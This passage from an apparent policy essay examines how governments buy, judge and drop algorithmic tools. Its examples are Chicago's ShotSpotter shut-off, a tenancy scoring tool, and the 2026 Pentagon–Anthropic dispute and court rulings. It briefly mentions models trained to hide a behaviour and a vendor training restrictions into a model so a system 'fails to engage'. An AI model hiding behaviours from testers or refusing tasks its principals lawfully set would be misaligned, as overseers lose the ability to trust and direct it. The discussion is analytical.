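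Brandon Johnson had campaigned for mayor on a promise not to renew the contract, and in February 2024 the city announced it would switch the system off that September. Johnson argued that it was expensive and unreliable, and that it led to overpolicing in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. He also blamed it for the death of 13-year-old Adam Toledo, whom an officer shot in 2021 while responding to an alert.

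New York and Chicago had similar evidence about alerts but decided differently, partly because they judged the tool by different purposes and partly because different people made the decision. In New York, the police department that used the tool made the decision and could decline the auditors' advice. In Chicago, an elected opponent of the tool made it, overruling the police superintendent and most of the city council.

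### What happened after the shut-off

Chicago's ShotSpotter contract was due to expire three days after the city announced it would stop using the system, so the city extended it while the police retrained staff and reorganised the district centres that handled alerts. A city working group advised keeping ShotSpotter until there was a replacement, but the city asked companies for ideas only when it switched the system off, seven months after deciding to end its use.

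Nine companies had bid to replace ShotSpotter in Chicago by April 2025. At a June 2026 hearing, officials expected to sign a contract the following February, according to CBS News' *Finding ShotSpotter replacement could take 8 more months*. The hearing also revealed that Chicago does not own the data SoundThinking collected there, which makes the old system harder to evaluate. In November, more than 72% of voters backed a return to gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum, and the council voted 43 to 7 to demand a contract within 30 days. Mayor Brandon Johnson wants a free trial first, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*.

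Researchers disagree about what the city lost by shutting off the sensors. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that police reached the most serious emergencies other than gunfire an average of 4.2 minutes faster in areas that no longer had sensors. Homicides in those areas were more than 32% lower in the nine months after the shut-off than in the nine months before, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026).

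Those comparisons are weak evidence that removing the tool helped. Response times improved across the city. The nine months before the shut-off also included a whole summer, when violence usually rises, while the nine months after did not. The researchers have said they did not conclude that removing the tool caused the faster responses. The figures are better evidence against the warnings that violence would surge.

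The main argument for ShotSpotter is that it helps shooting victims whom nobody reports. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which had helped set up the district centres, argued in *Op-Ed Chicago Tribune September 11, 2024* (2024) that alerts bring these victims first aid sooner. An alderman quoted in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* said the lab estimated that the tool saves 85 lives a year. The city never used alerts to dispatch paramedics, so any such benefit had to come through police officers. City data from 2024 showed an average response time of 11.9 minutes for alerts alone and 14.3 minutes for 911 calls alone, according to CBS News' *Many Chicago aldermen decry pending removal of ShotSpotter gun detection tech*.

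Studies of several places have found that ShotSpotter had little effect on crime. The inspector general cites a study of 68 large metropolitan counties that found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, a Vital City article by the leader of a federally funded evaluation in Chicago and Kansas City, concludes that cancelling made sense.

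In St Louis, 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed gunshot sensors. *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a recent study that also found fewer reports in Detroit, with no measurable change in average police response times. If residents stop calling because they assume the sensors will report gunfire, a city that removes the sensors may, at least for a while, hear about fewer shootings than it did before it bought them. It should therefore ask residents to start calling again.

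Chicago's tender asks for 95% accuracy, with locations reported within 60 seconds. If the new contract also ignores false alarms, a replacement could meet the target and still waste officers' time. The city needs an exit clause that sets a date for removing or disabling equipment and lets it verify that this happened. South Side Weekly obtained internal emails showing that the company quietly kept its sensors on in some cities that had cancelled their contracts. Evanston had a similar problem with its Flock cameras.

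### Paying for the same need elsewhere

Ending a contract saves its full cost only if the buyer no longer needs what it provided. Recent contract cuts at DHS illustrate this, although they had nothing to do with faults in AI. Under presidential orders to review contracts and reduce spending, the department ended all or part of 438 contracts between January and September 2025, according to GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*. It said it could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs.

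Nearly $10 billion of the $10.5 billion came from 30 ten-year contracts for IT services and equipment. DHS still needed what they covered, and in fiscal 2025 alone it committed more than $1.7 billion to meet the same needs through other government contracts. The $10.5 billion was also the most the department could have spent, and nobody knows how much it would have spent. By March 2026, it had cancelled $249 million in commitments on the 438 contracts but added $157 million for expenses such as settlements and work that continued under partly ended contracts, for a net reduction of $92 million.

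US federal agencies can end a contract whenever it is in the government's interest, but they generally have to pay for work already done and for reasonable costs of stopping. A council needs a similar right in its contract, and should include those payments when it estimates the cost of leaving.

### Staying, leaving or stopping at once

Suppose the council's contract has 24 months left, and the tenancy tool's wrong target leads to 30 wrong decisions a month, such as leaving a family in danger without a visit. The vendor promises a corrected version in six months, and the council thinks this version has a 50% chance of working. A replacement would take nine months. For simplicity, assume that a corrected tool or a replacement would make none of these mistakes.

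If the council stays and the correction works, it will make 6 × 30 = 180 wrong decisions. If the correction fails, it will make 24 × 30 = 720. The expected number is halfway between them, 450. Leaving means 9 × 30 = 270. If p is the probability that the correction works, the expected number from staying is:

180p + 720(1 − p) = 720 − 540p

This is below 270 only if p is more than about 83%. Few buyers could be that sure of a promise.

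The council has other options, because it can change its mind later or go back to manual work now. Officers without the tool also make mistakes, here assumed to be 20 a month:

| Option | Correction works | Correction fails | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool and wait for the correction | 180 | 720 | 450 |
| Keep the tool, and order a replacement in six months if the correction fails | 180 | 450 | 315 |
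| Keep the tool and order a replacement now | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Order a replacement now, but use the correction if it works | 180 | 270 | 225 |
| Stop at once and work manually until the replacement arrives | 180 | 180 | 180 |

Pursuing the correction and a replacement together is better than relying on either, though the council may have to pay for both. Stopping the tool at once is the best choice here, and accepting a successful correction at six months would reduce the expected number of wrong decisions further, to 150. But this depends on how many wrong decisions officers make without the tool. If they made 35 a month, nine months of manual work would produce 315, and the council should keep the tool running. It can estimate the manual rate by having officers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the scores, then checking what happened.

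The nine-month estimate is the most likely to be wrong. If the replacement took 15 months, leaving would produce 450 wrong decisions, the same as staying. Chicago officials say complex purchases of this kind typically take two to three years. The replacement may also have faults. If it arrived on time but led to 10 wrong decisions a month, the total for leaving would rise from 270 to 420.

The calculation counts every wrong decision equally, so the council may want to give the more serious ones extra weight. It should also keep the old scores, settings and logs after it stops using the tool, because people may challenge decisions years later. Chicago agreed to pay $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors had charged with murder in 2020 on the basis of a ShotSpotter alert. WTTW News reported the settlement more than a year after the sensors were shut off.

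## Who decides what the public interest is

Buyers that measure a tool against their own purpose assume that they speak for the public, but several bodies may claim to speak for the same residents. In Chicago, the mayor disagreed with most of the city council and most voters about gunshot detection.

Suppose the council that bought the tenancy tool to prevent homelessness votes to give the tool's scores to the team that takes tenants to court. The scores would then help the council choose whom to evict. People give at least four answers to the question of who may object.

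### Four answers

Ministers and councillors usually answer that elected governments decide, within the law, because voters can remove an elected government but not a software company or a housing officer. On this view, a tool that does what an elected government lawfully asks is aligned, even if many people dislike the request. The view is weak on what counts as lawful, because legislators write laws for the technology they know, and the body that buys a tool is usually the first to interpret those laws. South Wales Police and the Arkansas benefits agency both answered to elected officials. Courts found that both had acted unlawfully, but only after somebody sued.

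The tenancy tool's vendor might answer that it is entitled to refuse some uses, and its licence might forbid using the scores to choose whom to evict. Companies defend such limits by arguing that they know where their product fails, and that the people who run them do not give up their consciences by selling to a government. Buyers readily accept limits based on known failures, such as a warning that the tool is unreliable for commercial tenants. Moral limits are harder to defend because nobody elected the vendor. If few companies can supply a tool, one firm's moral view can become policy for every public body that depends on it. Buyers may also struggle to tell moral limits from technical ones, since a vendor that dislikes a use can call it unsafe.

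Housing officers could say that they have duties to tenants which the council did not create and cannot cancel. Older professions have developed this idea furthest. A British nurse must raise concerns about patient safety whatever the hospital's managers prefer, and a soldier must refuse an order that is plainly criminal. These duties help most in deciding how to treat one person, and much less in deciding whether one group's needs should come before another's. Professionals also disagree with each other, and have jobs and habits to protect. When call workers in Allegheny County objected to predicting foster care placement, they were partly arguing about what their own job should be.

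Tenants might answer that the people a tool affects must be able to contest its purpose as well as its mistakes. An appeal against one score does not allow this, because whoever hears it takes the purpose as given. Correcting the algorithm would not have satisfied the people in Arkansas who objected to how few hours of care the state gave every category. Under a moderate version of this answer, the council would publish the purpose, hear objections and reply with reasons. Deciding whom to hear is difficult, because tenants in arrears, families on the waiting list and taxpayers want different things, and the people who attend a hearing may be the best organised rather than the worst affected. People the police are watching may not know they have anything to contest.

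### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic over the use of Claude tested all four answers. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department had always barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. In autumn 2025, the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

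Anthropic gave both technical and moral reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company had based its proposals on what it knew about how its models fail. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

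The department based its case on democratic control. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the department also argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic.

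If the law did prohibit the uses covered by Anthropic's two limits, those limits would have restricted the department little, but the two sides would still have disagreed about who judges a borderline case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He described this as an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic had offered these calls as a way to allow exceptions, but a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to waiting for a company's permission.

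### One designation struck down and another upheld

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat it as essential to national security.

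Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a designation the government had never before given an American company.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*:

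| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's conduct | It openly insisted on contract terms, with no sign of covert sabotage | It trained restrictions into Claude, which is manipulation whatever the motive |
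| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts split partly because they applied different laws, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions from the department's continued negotiations with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that a deal was "very close". Judge Rita Lin in California found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals majority noted that the department had kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI, and took this as evidence that Anthropic's public statements were not the reason for the ban.

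The judges also differed on how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found no dispute that a deployed model does not change, that Anthropic cannot reach it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The appeals majority, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, emphasised that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might "fail to engage". Both points can be true, because a company that cannot change the current model still decides how to train the next one. Testing reduces that risk but does not remove it, as the experiment with 56 models trained to hide a behaviour showed. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

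Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, wrote that it left a contractor the choice to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could extend to any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

Neither court gave vendors a right to sell to the government on their own terms. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, but objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice. The two rulings support the elected government's claim to decide what it buys, but leave unsettled how far it may go against a company that refuses its terms.

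On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits in the court record.

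### What replacing Claude involved

The department ordered its staff and contractors to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Only its chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

Replacing Claude was slow because other systems depended on it. Maven, which Palantir runs, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel.

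Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified systems had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in the last days of September. On 5 October, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, the department announced that it had stopped using Claude, MyJoyOnline reports in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

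Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. A contractor had told Military Times in March that Claude was the best and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Neither offered test results, so their remarks are little evidence of whether the department gained or lost.

Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. A vendor's refusal works as a veto only when the buyer has no alternative. A department with three approved models would have to migrate to another if one company refused, but if it had only one, the refusal could hold up an operation.

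Professional duty had little visible effect inside the department. One official told Military Times that staff complied with the removal because "no one wants to end their career over this", though the official's complaint was about waste rather than ethics. People with less to lose were more outspoken. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity filed briefs for Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

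The people the government might watch had even less influence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the courts were deciding only whether the department had treated a company lawfully. Whether Americans should be subject to AI surveillance is mainly a question for Congress. The elected government's claim to decide what the public interest is is probably strongest for battlefield decisions, where divided authority can get people killed. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, because voters cannot easily hold a government to account for something they cannot see.

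### Buying only "unbiased" models

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully. The second bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

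The order's examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The administration argued that the government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda, and its main example of such an agenda was diversity, equity and inclusion. The concern about accuracy is reasonable, because a model that slanted the facts in thousands of official briefings would be misaligned with almost any public purpose, and a buyer might never learn that the developer had caused it.

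In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, in which it told agencies to carry out the order by writing the principles into their contracts for language models and collecting documents such as acceptable-use policies from vendors.

GSA published the first draft of its AI contract clause on 6 March 2026, the same week Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq (2026), the draft prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments" and let the government suspend or terminate for non-compliance. It would also have barred vendors from refusing to produce an output because of their own policies, which was close to what the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic.

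GSA dropped most of that wording about bias from the final clause it issued in September. The vendor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty, FedScoop reports. This closely follows the order's principle on truthfulness. The clause no longer explicitly bans ideological judgments, but the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Vendors must also supply documentation tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists them. The executive order still binds agencies, so they must meet a standard that their contracts no longer spell out.

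Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was, according to FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but objected that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts.

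An elected president can set standards for what the government buys, and a vendor that dislikes them can decline to sell. But those standards can conflict with professional duties. Suppose a public health doctor asks a model why women die in childbirth. She needs to know that maternal death rates in the United States differ greatly by race, even if she didn't ask about race. One official could call that information unsolicited, and another could call an answer without it inaccurate. Patients have the most at stake in this disagreement but are not party to the contract.

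### Two honest buyers, one set of results

Suppose two health agencies ask the same model the same 200 factual questions, and 30 of the answers mention racial differences that the question did not ask about. The first agency counts all 30 as unsolicited ideological content and reports a 15% failure rate. The second checks them against published statistics, finds that 28 are accurate and relevant, and reports a 1% failure rate. Neither agency has made a mistake or hidden anything. Asking 2,000 questions would make both rates more precise, but the agencies would still disagree.

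The same thing can happen with a scoring tool. For a council that wants to prevent homelessness, the tenancy tool's failure to flag most evicted households with small debts is strong evidence of misalignment. A council that bought the tool to recover large arrears could be satisfied with the same result. If Claude refused a surveillance task in one of the Pentagon's tests, the refusal would be correct under the 2025 terms but a defect under "all lawful uses".

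A buyer should write down the tool's purpose and let people challenge it before anyone tests the tool, because once the results are out, each side can see which definition favours it. For the tenancy tool, the statement would say that the council wants to help tenants keep their homes, name the decision and the law that authorise this, and define what counts as a missed case. It would also list forbidden uses, such as choosing whom to take to court.

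That process can include all four answers. Bidders state which uses they will refuse, so the council learns of any refusal before its officers depend on the tool. Housing officers say which uses would conflict with their duties. Tenants get perhaps 30 days to object, and a committee that did not choose the tool publishes replies to the objections. Elected councillors then adopt the statement and answer for it. If a later council wants to use the scores for evictions, it has to vote for the change in public and test the tool again.

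This takes time, and a defence ministry cannot publish everything it plans to do with a model. It could still show the statement to a legislative committee with security clearance. A written purpose would not have stopped the Pentagon from changing its mind about limits it had accepted for two years, but it could have prompted an earlier discussion of who decides borderline cases and how to end the contract.

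Consultation will not resolve every disagreement. If the two health agencies still disagree, they could agree to publish both figures, 15% and 1%, with the definition used for each.
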